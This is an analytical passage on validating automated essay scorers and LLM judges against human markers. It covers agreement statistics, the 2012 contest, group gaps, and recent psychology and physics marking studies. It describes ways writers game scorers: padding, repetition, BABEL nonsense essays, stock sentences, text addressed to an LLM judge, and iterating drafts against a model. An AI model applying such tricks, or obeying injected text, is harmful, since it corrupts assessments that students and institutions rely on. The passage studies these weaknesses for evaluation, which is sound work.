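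### Agreement through length

A scorer can pass these tests while measuring very little. Suppose historians score eight essays from 1 to 6 for the quality of their argument. A machine ignores the argument and gives each essay one point per 100 words, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Essay | Words | Historians' score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 210 | 2 | 2 |
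| C | 290 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 310 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 380 | 4 | 4 |
| F | 420 | 5 | 4 |
| G | 510 | 5 | 5 |
| H | 590 | 6 | 6 |

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is .95. The historians paid no attention to length, but the students with more to say wrote more. A regression on these essays would give length a large weight for the same reason, since it weights features that predict the scores, whether or not they cause good marks. Adding a few features such as spelling would make little difference.

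Then two more students hand in essays. One makes a superb case in 240 words and gets a 6 from the historians and a 2 from the machine. The other rambles for 600 words and gets a 2 from the historians and a 6 from the machine. QWK for all ten essays drops to .40. The machine's scoring method is the same as before, but its scores agreed with the historians' only as long as the better essays were also the longer ones.

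An essay-scoring engine can agree closely with human raters without being valid. Attali and Burstein acknowledged that a program that considered only length could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other, yet would clearly not be valid. Newer technology has not removed this problem. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a language model fine-tuned on human scores. It agreed with human raters at a QWK of .87 but still gave higher scores to essays that simply repeated the same text.

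Length tracks quality more closely on some assignments than on others. Perelman combined data from College Board reports with tests at MIT, and found that length accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes to write, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. In one study of psychology coursework with a limit of 1,250 words, it accounted for 1.7%. The assignments differed in more than time, so these figures don't isolate its effect. Still, they give a university good reason not to rely on an engine's agreement with human raters on a timed test when marking 2,000-word essays written at home. Nearly all of those essays will be about 2,000 words long, so an engine that relied on length would lose its best predictor of scores.

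Better evidence comes from comparing scores with something other than a rater's opinion of the same essay. Attali and Burstein looked at almost 2,000 school students who had each written two essays. The correlation between e-rater's scores on the two essays was .59, about the same as for the average of two human raters (.58) and higher than for a single rater. After correcting for inconsistency in both kinds of score, they found a correlation of .97 between e-rater and human raters, which they took to mean that the two measured almost the same thing. But students who write a lot on one occasion tend to do so on the next. In Page's trial, the lengths of two essays that the same pupil wrote about a month apart had a correlation of .55. The consistency of scores across essays could therefore be due in large part to length.

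Powers and colleagues compared human and machine essay scores with indicators of writing skill from outside the test. Their data covered more than 2,000 prospective graduate students and included grades in courses that required writing, samples of coursework and students' views of their own success as writers. Both sets of scores correlated modestly with these indicators, but the machine's correlations were somewhat weaker. The first e-rater therefore measured something real about writing, but apparently less of it than human readers did.

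### Allowing for errors in the human marks

Agreement also depends on the human raters. In the essays from the 2012 contest described below, the correlation between two raters ranged from .63 on one question to .85 on another. An engine can look worse on the first question just because the raters there were less careful.

Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) tries to remove this effect. It compares the machine's score, M, with the true score, T, which is the average that an essay would get from an endless supply of raters:

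PRMSE = 1 − mean of (M − T)² ÷ variance of T

Nobody can observe T, but if two people independently score a random sample of essays, their disagreements show how much of the variance in human scores is rater error. Subtracting that error variance from the mean squared difference between machine and human scores gives the numerator, and subtracting it from the variance of the human scores gives the denominator.

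Suppose historians' scores have a variance of 1.00, of which 0.40 is rater error, and the mean squared difference between the machine's scores and a historian's is 0.55. Then PRMSE is 1 − (0.55 − 0.40) ÷ (1.00 − 0.40) = .75. Without subtracting rater error, the figure would be 1 − 0.55 ÷ 1.00 = .45. If more careful historians mark the same essays, with an error variance of only 0.15, the variance of their scores falls to 0.75 and the mean squared difference to 0.30. The machine's scores have not changed, and PRMSE stays at .75, but the uncorrected figure rises to .60.

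In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems in the presence of label noise*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) tested this with simulated scores for 10,000 responses. One set of machine scores had an average correlation of .69 with pairs of raters who often disagreed, and .86 with pairs who seldom did. Subtracting machine agreement from human agreement, as in the second of the 2012 criteria, did not solve the problem, but PRMSE stayed between .76 and .82. To use PRMSE, Loukina and colleagues recommend double-marking at least 1,000 responses, or perhaps 500 if the raters agree well, which is more than most university departments could manage.

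The same theory explains why a machine can agree with human raters better than they agree with each other, a result vendors like to advertise. On one set of essays by prospective teachers, for example, the typical correlation was .72 between the computer and a human and .65 between two humans. If two raters' scores correlate at .64, a machine that predicted the true score perfectly would correlate at .80 with each rater, because only one of the two scores in each comparison would contain rater error. A machine can therefore get this result just by avoiding the random errors of individual raters, without understanding essays better than people do.

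PRMSE does not correct for errors that raters share. If every historian who rates the essays gives extra points for elegant prose, a scoring engine that does the same gets a higher PRMSE.

There is no agreed minimum for PRMSE. To look for one, Casabianca and colleagues took data on 11,532 pupils from a school English test that helps decide who needs language support, and deliberately worsened the machine scores on one writing question. When PRMSE was below .70, pupils' overall scores could change noticeably. In the shortest version of the test, where the question carried less than 9% of the available points, one change that reduced PRMSE to .66 moved about 8% of pupils to a different proficiency level. Casabianca and colleagues suggest .70 as a minimum, but warn that below about .95 the machine may still introduce irrelevant influences into the scores. They also mention a question on which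 an engine had a QWK of .86, well above the usual threshold, but a PRMSE of only .25. In the history department, where one essay can supply the whole mark, a machine's errors would have much more effect than on a question worth a few points.

### The contest of 2012

The best-known claim that machines can match human raters comes from a contest sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared engines from nine testing companies on about 22,000 essays, divided into eight sets, from six American states. They concluded that the engines could produce scores similar to human ones. Shermis's university reported "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in a press release.

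Perelman (2024) disputes this on several grounds in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*. The study never defined the writing ability that the scores were meant to reflect. Four of the eight sets were short answers about a reading passage, which the states scored for content, not writing. In five sets, the average response was between about 99 and 173 words long. The organisers also removed the paragraph breaks, so no engine could use them to judge an essay's organisation.

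Perelman's most serious objection is that Shermis and Hamner measured human reliability by comparing one rater with another, but measured the machines against an official "resolved" score. In the four short-answer sets, that was the higher of the two human scores. If an answer deserves 3.4, two raters might give it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4, and three of those four pairs resolve to a 4. An engine could learn to round up, but the human raters did not know they would be held to the higher score. On one of these sets, scored from 0 to 3, the two raters averaged 1.79 and 1.73. The resolved scores averaged 1.90, and the engines' averages ran from 1.84 to 1.95.

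When Perelman excluded these four sets, the human raters did clearly better than the engines on exact agreement, agreement within one point and ordinary kappa. Results on QWK and correlation were mixed. The engines had the higher QWK on the three sets whose resolved score combined both raters. This comparison is uneven because a combined score contains less random error than a single rater's and is easier to predict. The humans had the higher QWK on the one set whose official score came from a single reader, where humans and engines were compared with the same kind of score. Perelman considers these results some support for the human raters, but not conclusive.

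Jaison Morgan, one of the project's senior managers, defended the choice of essays, saying that the team had spent three months asking every state for longer ones and that the states classified these short pieces as essays. This is a fair answer to the complaint about length, but it does not address the one about resolved scores. Shermis and Hamner published a version of the study in a 2013 handbook that Shermis co-edited, and other chapters in the book cited it as evidence that engines can match human readers. The contest shows that engines could predict the states' scores fairly well, but not that they marked writing as well as people did.

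### How overall agreement can hide a gap for one group

Groups of students may differ in the features an engine counts, even when human raters consider their essays equally good. Attali and Burstein mention an analysis of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, in which test takers from Asia scored higher than others on organisation and lower on grammar, usage and mechanics. Shifting weight from grammar to organisation therefore raises the scores of Asian test takers relative to the rest, whether or not their essays are better.

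A check on overall agreement can easily miss a scoring gap that affects one group of students. Suppose a machine marks 1,000 essays, 100 of them by students who learned English as a second language, and both human and machine scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the machine scores those 100 students 0.45 points lower than human raters do and the other 900 students 0.05 points higher. These differences cancel out, so the overall means are identical and the machine passes the test for mean differences. If quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) would have been .80 without the gap, it falls only to about .79. Yet the second-language students lose 0.45 standard deviations, three times the usual limit of 0.15. If half of them would have passed under human marking, only about a third would pass under the machine, assuming their scores follow a bell curve.

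In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (2012), Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali compared e-rater's scores with those of human raters by gender, ethnicity and country, using essays from the TOEFL and the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. The scores were very similar for most groups but differed notably for some. Test takers from mainland China, in particular, scored higher with e-rater than with human raters. The testing programmes adopted rules to limit the effect of these differences on reported scores.

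A department can look for gaps by calculating each group's mean difference between machine and human marks, but the result is unreliable for small groups. With the level of disagreement in the example above and only 20 second-language students, chance alone could move their mean difference by almost 0.3 points in either direction.

A gap also doesn't show which scorer is wrong. The machine may be penalising unidiomatic phrasing, or the historians may be making generous allowances for it. Adding marks from more historians would not settle the matter if they all made the same allowances. The department could instead repeat the earlier test with edited essays and have both the historians and the machine mark both versions, without telling the historians who wrote them.

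## How writers raise machine scores without writing better

When a history department compares its LLM judge with its historians, it usually uses old essays, written by students who expected a historian to read them. Once students know that a machine will mark their work, some will write for the machine. Gaming means raising a score without improving in the construct, the skill the score is meant to measure. A student who restates her conclusion three times because the engine counts words is gaming, but one who learns to punctuate because it counts comma errors is not, since she has become a slightly better writer.

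### How a proxy stops working

Essay length and rare words both predict scores as long as writers aren't trying to exploit them. Students who read widely tend to use rare words, for example. But a student who wants a higher score can add length and rare words without improving the argument.

Suppose a scoring engine gives half a point for every 100 words, plus half a point for each rare word per 100 words. Six students write essays without knowing the formula. A tutor then explains it to the two weakest, A and B, who each add 200 words of restatement and use three more rare words per 100.

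| Student | Historians' score | Words at first | Rare words per 100 at first | Machine's score at first | Machine's score after A and B are coached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 200 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| B | 3 | 300 | 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| C | 3 | 300 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| D | 4 | 400 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| E | 5 | 500 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| F | 6 | 500 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Before coaching, the machine's scores correlate at .96 with the historians'. If the historians think no better of the padded essays, the correlation falls to .29 after coaching, and A and B rank above E.

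If the tutor coached all six students, each would gain 2.5 points and the correlation would return to .96. The ranking would be right again, but A and B would still pass an exam with a pass mark of 4. If the scale stopped at 6, the other four students would all get the top score.

The psychologist Donald Campbell described the general pattern in 1976. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators while teachers aimed at general competence, but lost this value when scores became the goal of teaching. Because a student who games a study hint deceives only herself, the law gives reason to expect students to game a degree mark more than a hint.

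### Experts who set out to mislead e-rater

ETS tested e-rater, its essay-scoring engine, for this weakness before using it on the GRE. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping e-rater*, invited people to write GRE essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. The researchers told them how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. E-rater and two trained readers then scored the 63 essays from 1 to 6. The readers did not know what each writer intended.

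The writers expected e-rater to overrate 30 essays, and it overrated 26. Three got at least three points more from e-rater than from the readers, five got two to three points more, twelve got one to one and a half more, and six got half a point more. The writers had more trouble getting e-rater to score essays too low. They succeeded with 10 of the 24 they expected it to underrate, never by more than two points. This is probably because anyone can add features that an engine counts, but it takes skill to write an essay that people admire and that lacks those features.

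Writers produced the largest gaps by copying the same paragraphs several times. Repeating one paragraph with a reworded opening, a few new key words and reordered sentences also worked well. Other writers succeeded with faulty logic or rambling, as long as they used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

Across all the essays, the two readers' scores correlated at .82 with each other, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only .42 and .37. We can infer little about ordinary exams from these figures, because most of the writers were trying to make e-rater and the readers disagree. But the figures support the warning from Powers and colleagues about using e-rater as the only scorer in a high-stakes test. Later versions of e-rater flagged repetitive essays and sent them straight to human raters, according to a 2014 summary by Powers and colleagues. That deals with the copied paragraphs,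 but not with fluent essays that miss the point.

### Nonsense that earned top marks

In 2014 Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at MIT, and three undergraduates built a program to test a claim by defenders of scoring engines that experts could fool a machine but students could not. The Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, takes one to three keywords and, without understanding them, builds an essay of long, rare words in mostly well-formed sentences. They based it largely on ETS's published description of e-rater's features and built it in four weeks, meeting weekly.

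Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists results from a GRE practice website where e-rater alone scored the essays. Of 38 essays, 16 got a 6, the highest score, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. The four that got a 4 were the shortest, at 481 to 536 words, and every essay that got a 6 had at least 896. One further essay, at 1,071 words, got no credit because it was over the limit. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes an essay that earned a 6 with sentences such as "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." By contrast, several early engines gave the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

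Perelman's experiment shows that an essay can get a top score without meaning anything. This is a narrower finding than his conclusion that e-rater fails to measure any reasonable version of writing ability. Students who write in good faith nearly always mean something, and for them earlier ETS research found modest correlations between e-rater's scores and other signs of writing skill. But a university can't rely on those correlations if its students have a reason to stop writing in good faith.

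### The detector and the rejoinder

ETS researchers responded by building a detector, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They used BABEL to generate 106,239 essays on 100 questions from three high-stakes tests. A 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or 5, and none of its existing warnings went off. A 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores, but the researchers still considered them much higher than the essays deserved.

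They then trained a classifier on e-rater's own features to tell BABEL essays from real ones. On new essays, it flagged all 21,851 from BABEL and none of the 19,409 real ones. The task was easy because BABEL's vocabulary is so strange that its scores on the vocabulary feature did not overlap with those of real students. E-rater had added the extra credit for rare words with no check on whether any student writes that way.

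The researchers also ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real exams. Their abstract reports 76 flagged essays, but their counts for the separate tasks add up to 90. Either way, the detector flagged about two essays in 10,000, and human raters had given nearly all of these a 1 or judged them impossible to score. The detector is an excellent defence against BABEL.

Perelman replied that BABEL was never the threat, because nobody can run it in an exam room. But students can learn to memorise long, rare words, double their adverbs and adjectives, and write at length, as BABEL does, and test-preparation companies know enough about e-rater to teach this. Such an essay still has an argument of sorts, and its vocabulary is not strange enough to stand out. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay with some nonsense mixed into reasonable text may be harder to detect than pure BABEL.

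It is less clear how much students gain from the coached strategies. Cahill and colleagues describe an experiment by Bejar and others in which a program replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. E-rater's score did not change for 80 to 90% of the essays. Perelman fairly objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, but nobody has shown how much a student could gain by memorising fifty such words.

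The gap between e-rater's scores and human scores for test takers from mainland China offers some indirect evidence of coaching. On one of the two GRE essays, Ramineni, Williamson and Weng (2011) found that they averaged 2.96 from human raters and 3.41 from e-rater. In Taiwan, where Mandarin is also widely spoken, the averages were 2.76 and 2.73. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali suggest that coaching schools on the mainland have students memorise long passages of generic, correct prose, which human raters mark down as off topic but e-rater does not. The gap was smaller on the other essay, which asks for a critique of a particular argument and so leaves less room for memorised text. Perelman points to another possible cause, which is that e-rater misses about half of all errors with "a" and "the", but this does not easily explain why there was almost no gap in Taiwan. None of these researchers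 observed what the coaching schools taught.

### Pairing the engine with a human rater

A testing organisation can also have a person read every essay. When ETS brought e-rater into the GRE in 2008, it used the engine only as a check. If the human's score and e-rater's were within half a point, the human's score stood. If not, a second person read the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores. A padded essay that got a 3 from the first reader and a 5 from e-rater would go to a second reader, and the padding would raise the final score only if it impressed that reader.

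This protection takes a good deal of human time. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) estimated that 41% of essays on one task and 47% on the other would still need a second human reading. It also depends on e-rater's score never counting toward the result, and organisations have a reason to count it. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005) report a study of 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. The researchers used scores from one occasion to try to predict each person's total from four or more human ratings on the other.

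| Scoring of each essay | Predictions within half a point |
|---|---|
| One human | 72.9% |
| One human, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% |
| Two humans | 76.6% |
| One human combined with e-rater | 77.7% |

Combining the scores gave the best predictions, by a small margin. But the machine's score did not yet count for those test takers, so they had no reason to write for it, and the comparison can't show how well the method would predict once it did count. By 2020 the ETS website, as Perelman quotes it, said the final score was the average of the human's and e-rater's scores when the two closely agreed. If "closely" still meant half a point, gaming could lift an essay at most a quarter of a point above the human's score. If it meant a full point, the limit would be half a point, which could matter near a pass mark.

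Pairing each machine score with a human score exposes only the tricks that don't also fool the human rater. If a tired rater is also impressed by length, the two scores will agree and the check will miss the error. A university that adopts an LLM judge to avoid reading every essay gives up this defence.

### What happens when researchers spoil good essays

Another way to study gaming is to make real essays worse in a controlled way and see whether their scores fall. Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) did this in *Calling Out Bluff*, using essays from the 2012 contest and five scorers of the time: four neural networks and one engine built on hand-made features. They changed up to a quarter of each essay by adding song lyrics, false statements or unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, repeating or deleting lines, shuffling sentences, or spoiling the grammar.

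When the researchers added song lyrics, 92% of human annotators lowered the score, and the average reduction was 33%. For false statements, the figures were 80% and 24%. The machines varied a lot. Two of them, including the engine with hand-made features, barely changed their scores when text was added, typically moving them up or down by 6 to 12% of the scale. A third raised about half of the scores and lowered the other half. A fourth lowered roughly nine in ten, by an average of 27% of the scale. Singla and colleagues conclude that no published model was robust, which seems too harsh a judgment of the fourth. False statements such as "Water is made of chlorine" were a particular problem, since on half of the questions two scorers gave higher marks to about half of the essays that contained them.

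The fifth scorer used BERT, and its designers built it to catch shuffled and off-topic essays. That protection evidently did not extend to BABEL essays, which it gave an average of 5.6 on one question scored from 1 to 6, the highest of the five scorers. Singla and colleagues also tried training scorers on the spoiled essays and found only marginal improvement.

These systems are now old, and more recent results depend heavily on how developers use the language model. Ravindran and Choi's fine-tuned model rewarded repetition, and its scores changed by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale when they duplicated the text. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports the opposite result for a test that asks students how they would respond to a difficult situation, such as two friends quarrelling over a group project. The scoring system uses GPT-5-series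 models to look for particular qualities in an answer, such as ways of resolving a conflict. A simple regression, trained on human ratings, then turns these findings into a score from 1 to 5.

Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers from 318 students and scored them again:

| Version of the answer | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer pasted in twice | 107 | 2.82 |
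| Added sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Added restatement of the situation | 96 | 3.12 |
| Added stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgemental | 66 | 3.28 |

Padding did not raise scores, and repetition lowered them slightly. The system also gave very low scores to answers that belonged to a different question. Only the stock sentence raised the average, by 0.17 points. Adding it also narrowed the spread of scores, which may mean that weak answers gained more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan tested only one such sentence, but a coaching company could test hundreds.

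Spelling errors had little effect until the researchers had altered about a third of all characters, which left the text hardly readable to a person. That tolerance is useful in a test of teamwork but would be a defect in a test of written English. The results are encouraging, but they come from the company that built the system. They also come from short answers in a test used mostly to give students feedback, and a 2,000-word history essay has many more places to hide padding.

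Some changes to a student's writing can make its score lower than it should be. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports that typing errors and randomly inserted words made a language model's grades less accurate, and that replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy the most. Some of this apparent loss of accuracy may be correct marking, because some of the synonyms changed the meaning. Even so, the memorised word lists that critics feared would raise e-rater scores could lower scores from a language-model judge.

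When a language model grades an essay, text addressed to the judge instead of the reader can also change the score, a weakness that earlier engines lacked. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) discusses this risk.

Students may also find it easier to discover what raises a judge's scores. Perelman's team had to work from published papers about e-rater. A student whose university marks essays with a widely available model can give that model the rubric and her draft, change a paragraph, and keep whichever version scores higher. She may not be able to tell which changes improve the essay and which exploit the judge's errors.

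### Effects on teaching

Washback is the effect of a test and its scoring on what teachers teach and students learn. Perelman predicts that machine scoring will push teachers to drill students in word lists, inflated prose and the five-paragraph essay. He expects more harm to students who can't afford coaching, because they will believe ETS when it tells test takers that the GRE essays are mainly about critical thinking, while coached students will learn to write long essays with rare words. An annotated bibliography from NCTE, the American association of English teachers, includes a similar argument by Herrington and Moran that machine scoring may teach students to value the surface of language above its content.

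These are reasonable predictions, but they are not measurements. Perelman cites general research on teaching to the test and a 1983 report about placement essays at Brooklyn College. Readers there found a batch of essays that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. People scored those essays, so machine scoring can't have been the cause. Teachers will drill a formula for human readers too, although these readers noticed it. It is also unclear whether machine scoring explains the coaching in mainland China, because students at those schools had to satisfy human raters as well as e-rater.

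To measure washback from machine scoring, researchers would need to compare schools that adopted it with similar schools that did not, and have teachers read essays from both without knowing which schools used it. The essays should come from ordinary coursework, because essays from the test itself would show only how well pupils had adapted to it. Australia planned to have machines score the writing in its national school tests by 2020, which might have allowed such a comparison, but it postponed the plan indefinitely after criticism. There is even less evidence about washback from LLM judges. Walsh and Ivan altered the answers themselves, so their results can't show what students would learn to write after a year of marks from the same judge.

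## What language-model judges reward in student work

Perelman's team and ETS's volunteers wrote essays to mislead e-rater and so learned what it rewarded. Most students write in good faith, so a history department also needs to know what an LLM judge rewards in ordinary work. Three British studies from 2026 compared marks given by recent models and by university staff in psychology, physics and the biosciences.

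### Three models and 761 psychology assignments

OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge, collected 761 essays and other long assignments that 125 psychology students had submitted for formal assessment. Cambridge supplied 133, Nottingham 172 and Manchester Metropolitan 456. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark each one out of 100, without giving them any marked examples. OpRaise published the first results in *AI in University Assessment* in May 2026. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues published a fuller analysis, *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, in October 2026.

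UK universities sort marks into five bands, from First (70 or more) and Upper Second (60 to 69) down to Fail (below 40). The table gives Corsi and colleagues' results for a weighted average of the three models, on the 608 assignments they had not used to choose prompts. It also shows how often a program would match the human band if it gave every assignment an Upper Second.

| University | Models match the human band | "Always Upper Second" matches | Average difference in marks | QWK |
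|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 53% | 5.2 | .61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | about 50% | 5.2 | .42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 36% | 8.3 | .34 |

Cambridge was the only place where the models clearly beat a program that assigns marks without reading the work. Their marks carried some information about quality everywhere, since that program would have a QWK of 0, but all three of the models' QWKs are below the .70 that testing organisations commonly require.

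The University of Cambridge's press release, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, attributes the gap between universities to the range of grades at each. Corsi and colleagues later tested this explanation. If Manchester Metropolitan had the same mix of grade bands as Cambridge, the 3.1-mark difference in average error would shrink by only 0.4 marks. The models were less accurate on Manchester Metropolitan's work in almost every band. The assignments, the students' writing or the consistency of the human marks could each be responsible, but the data can't separate their effects.

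The researchers also tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments. The versions differed in how much of the rubric they included, whether they gave the usual distribution of grades, and whether the model had to mark directly, criterion by criterion, or by choosing a band first. The full rubric helped no model and added 1.26 marks to Gemini's average error. The best prompts for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric. Good agreement with historians therefore wouldn't establish the first assumption in Kane's argument, that the judge applied the department's rubric.

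### Consistent marks and shared errors

The models usually gave an essay the same mark each time they scored it. When OpRaise had them re-mark 100 essays over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT 84%. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated marks are identical, was 1.00 for Gemini and Claude and .97 for GPT. In a larger check by Corsi and colleagues, however, GPT put about 13% of assignments in more than one band over five runs.

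The models also agreed with one another far better than with the human markers, with a QWK above .74 for every pair. All three chose the same band for only 56% of the submissions. At least two chose the same band for over 99%, but two must match whenever all three choose between the same two neighbouring bands.

This inconsistency may matter to students. OpRaise held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students, who tolerated differences between human markers more readily than differences between AI systems. Participants struggled to tell human from AI feedback of the same length, but some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. On the wider view of validity, these reactions are a reason to study how AI marking affects trust and motivation, but they do not measure those effects because participants were mostly discussing AI marking as a future possibility.

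Corsi and colleagues found that averaging the models' marks did little to cancel out their errors. All three models missed the human mark in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers conclude that when a panel of models shares a bias, the models' agreement can be mistaken for corroboration.

This warning is sensible, but a single human mark can't show whether the model or the marker is wrong. Suppose an essay deserves 66 and a tired marker gives it 60. Three perfect judges would all give 66, and the analysis would count all three as 6 marks too high. Corsi and colleagues also held the human mark constant and found correlations of .74 to .78 between the models' errors, but this doesn't remove the problem. Among essays that people marked at 60, some deserve 66 and others 55. Good judges would agree on which, so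 their measured errors would still be correlated.

### How much of the compression comes from human error

Error in the human marks also complicates OpRaise's best-known finding, that the models gave middling marks to everything. The standard deviation of their marks ranged from 0.47 of the human figure (Gemini at Cambridge) to 0.82 (Claude at Nottingham). OpRaise calls this a central tendency bias. But human marks vary partly because of error, so a judge that made no errors would spread its marks less than people do:

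error-free judge's standard deviation ÷ human standard deviation = √(reliability of the human marks)

If the reliability is 0.6, an error-free judge should have a ratio of about 0.77. Claude's 0.82 at Nottingham would then not indicate compression, but Gemini's 0.47 would, because human error could explain it only if the reliability were as low as 0.22. Corsi and colleagues cite a study of a UK psychology degree in which correlations between first and second markers on compulsory units ranged from .47 to .93. These correlations estimate the reliability of one marker, so an error-free judge's ratio should be between about 0.69 and 0.96. Other staff also checked the marks for many assignments, which may have made those marks more reliable than one person's.

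The spread of marks is a weak test, though, because a judge's random errors widen it. The slope of the models' marks against the human marks is more informative. For every 10 marks separating two assignments in the human marking, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. With a reliability of 0.6 in the human marking, an error-free judge's marks would differ by 6. If the models' marks were unrelated to the human markers' errors, the models were therefore giving only 4 to 5 marks for every 10 marks of real difference in quality.

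OpRaise reports that the models scored an essay with a human mark of 75 several points lower, and one with a mark of 50 several points higher. Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect judge, because human marks contain error. Some essays marked at 75 deserve it, and others deserve 68 but were marked generously. If the average mark is 63 and the reliability is 0.6, a perfect judge would give essays marked at 75 an average of 70, and essays marked at 50 an average of 55. The observed gaps were larger, with the models averaging 11.9 points below the human marks for Firsts and 11.6 points above them for work below 50. Human error probably explains a good part of these gaps but not all of them.

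Having historians mark a sample of essays again, without seeing the first mark, would settle much of this. If the essays that first got 75 average 70 the second time, and the judge gives them 66, then the judge is about 4 marks too low rather than 9. The second marks would also show whether three models that disagree with the first historian tend to agree with the second.

As well as compressing the marks, the models ranked some work differently from the human markers. Corsi and colleagues recalculated QWK as a share of the highest value possible given the spread of the two sets of marks. A judge that ranked the work perfectly but bunched its marks would score 1. The average of the three models scored .72 at Cambridge, .49 at Nottingham and .42 at Manchester Metropolitan. Stretching the marks to match the human spread therefore enlarged the errors too. For Claude, adding 3.9 to every mark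 cut the average error from 7.4 to 6.7, but stretching the marks as well raised it to 7.6.

### When rich vocabulary deserves credit

OpRaise's May report found that the models gave higher marks to essays with more words, a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more words that connect ideas. It described the links between these features and human marks as broadly negligible. The press release summed up the result as "style over substance".

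The October analysis by Corsi and colleagues is less damning. They combined 33 measures of each text into six components. Length and density of information predicted both the human and the models' marks, as did richness of vocabulary. Sentence complexity was the only component that predicted the models' marks but not the human ones. Cohesion, or how ideas connect, predicted neither after accounting for the other components.

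The models still relied more on such features, or on qualities that go with them. The six components and the university together accounted for 32 to 37% of the variation in each model's marks, but only 11% of the variation in the human marks. The human figure is too low because no feature of an essay can predict a marker's random error. With a reliability of 0.6, the corrected figure is about 18%, around half of the models'.

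Whether this is a fault depends on the construct. Sophisticated writing is normally irrelevant in a test of how people would handle a quarrel between friends, and Walsh and Ivan consider it a strength of their system that writing style had little effect on its scores. In a test of written English, vocabulary may be part of the construct. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, used essays by English learners that human raters had scored on six traits, including vocabulary. A judge that ignored vocabulary in those essays would underrepresent the construct. The older open-weight models they tested had a different problem, often scoring traits such as grammar more harshly than people did.

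Psychology essays fall somewhere in between. All three universities' criteria included style, structure and presentation, as well as the use of sources and critical argument. A student may score higher on a count of varied or uncommon words by correctly distinguishing "negative reinforcement" from "punishment", which shows knowledge of psychology, or by replacing "use" with "utilise" throughout, which does not. Longer essays may likewise contain more evidence or more padding.

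Correlations can't separate these cases. To separate them, an editor could simplify the ordinary words in a sample of essays and leave the technical terms and the argument unchanged. If the judge's marks fell but marks from psychologists who had not seen the originals did not fall, the judge would be rewarding vocabulary that the psychologists consider irrelevant. OpRaise did not run such an experiment.

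### Physics answers, essays and plots

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested five models at Durham University: GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their main measure was rank correlation, which compares only how the judge and the human markers ordered the work.

The models did well on structured questions, most of which have a definite right answer. Without the correct solution, their rank correlations with human marks were .61 to .69 on 771 university exam questions and .72 to .85 on 1,151 school and textbook questions. The school and textbook correlations rose to between .82 and .89 when the models had the correct solution. Older GPT models had written all the answers, so the results may not fully apply to students' work.

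The researchers then supplied false solutions to the school and textbook questions, with errors such as a changed sign or a number ten times too large. The average error of the five models combined was 8% of the available marks with the correct solution, 13% with no solution and 32% with a false one. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had given full marks. A single misprint in a mark scheme could therefore lower the marks of every student who answered correctly. The rank correlation fell only from .85 to .77, so a department that checked just the order of the marks could miss these errors.

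When the models were not given the correct solution, they sometimes rewarded answers for looking right. All five gave full marks to 13 wrong answers, typically ones with a plausible number and sensible units. When they were given the solution, that number fell to two, but the number of answers that all five wrongly gave zero rose from nine to twelve. The models could be too strict about rounding, for example by rejecting 9.361 yards when the textbook had 9.4.

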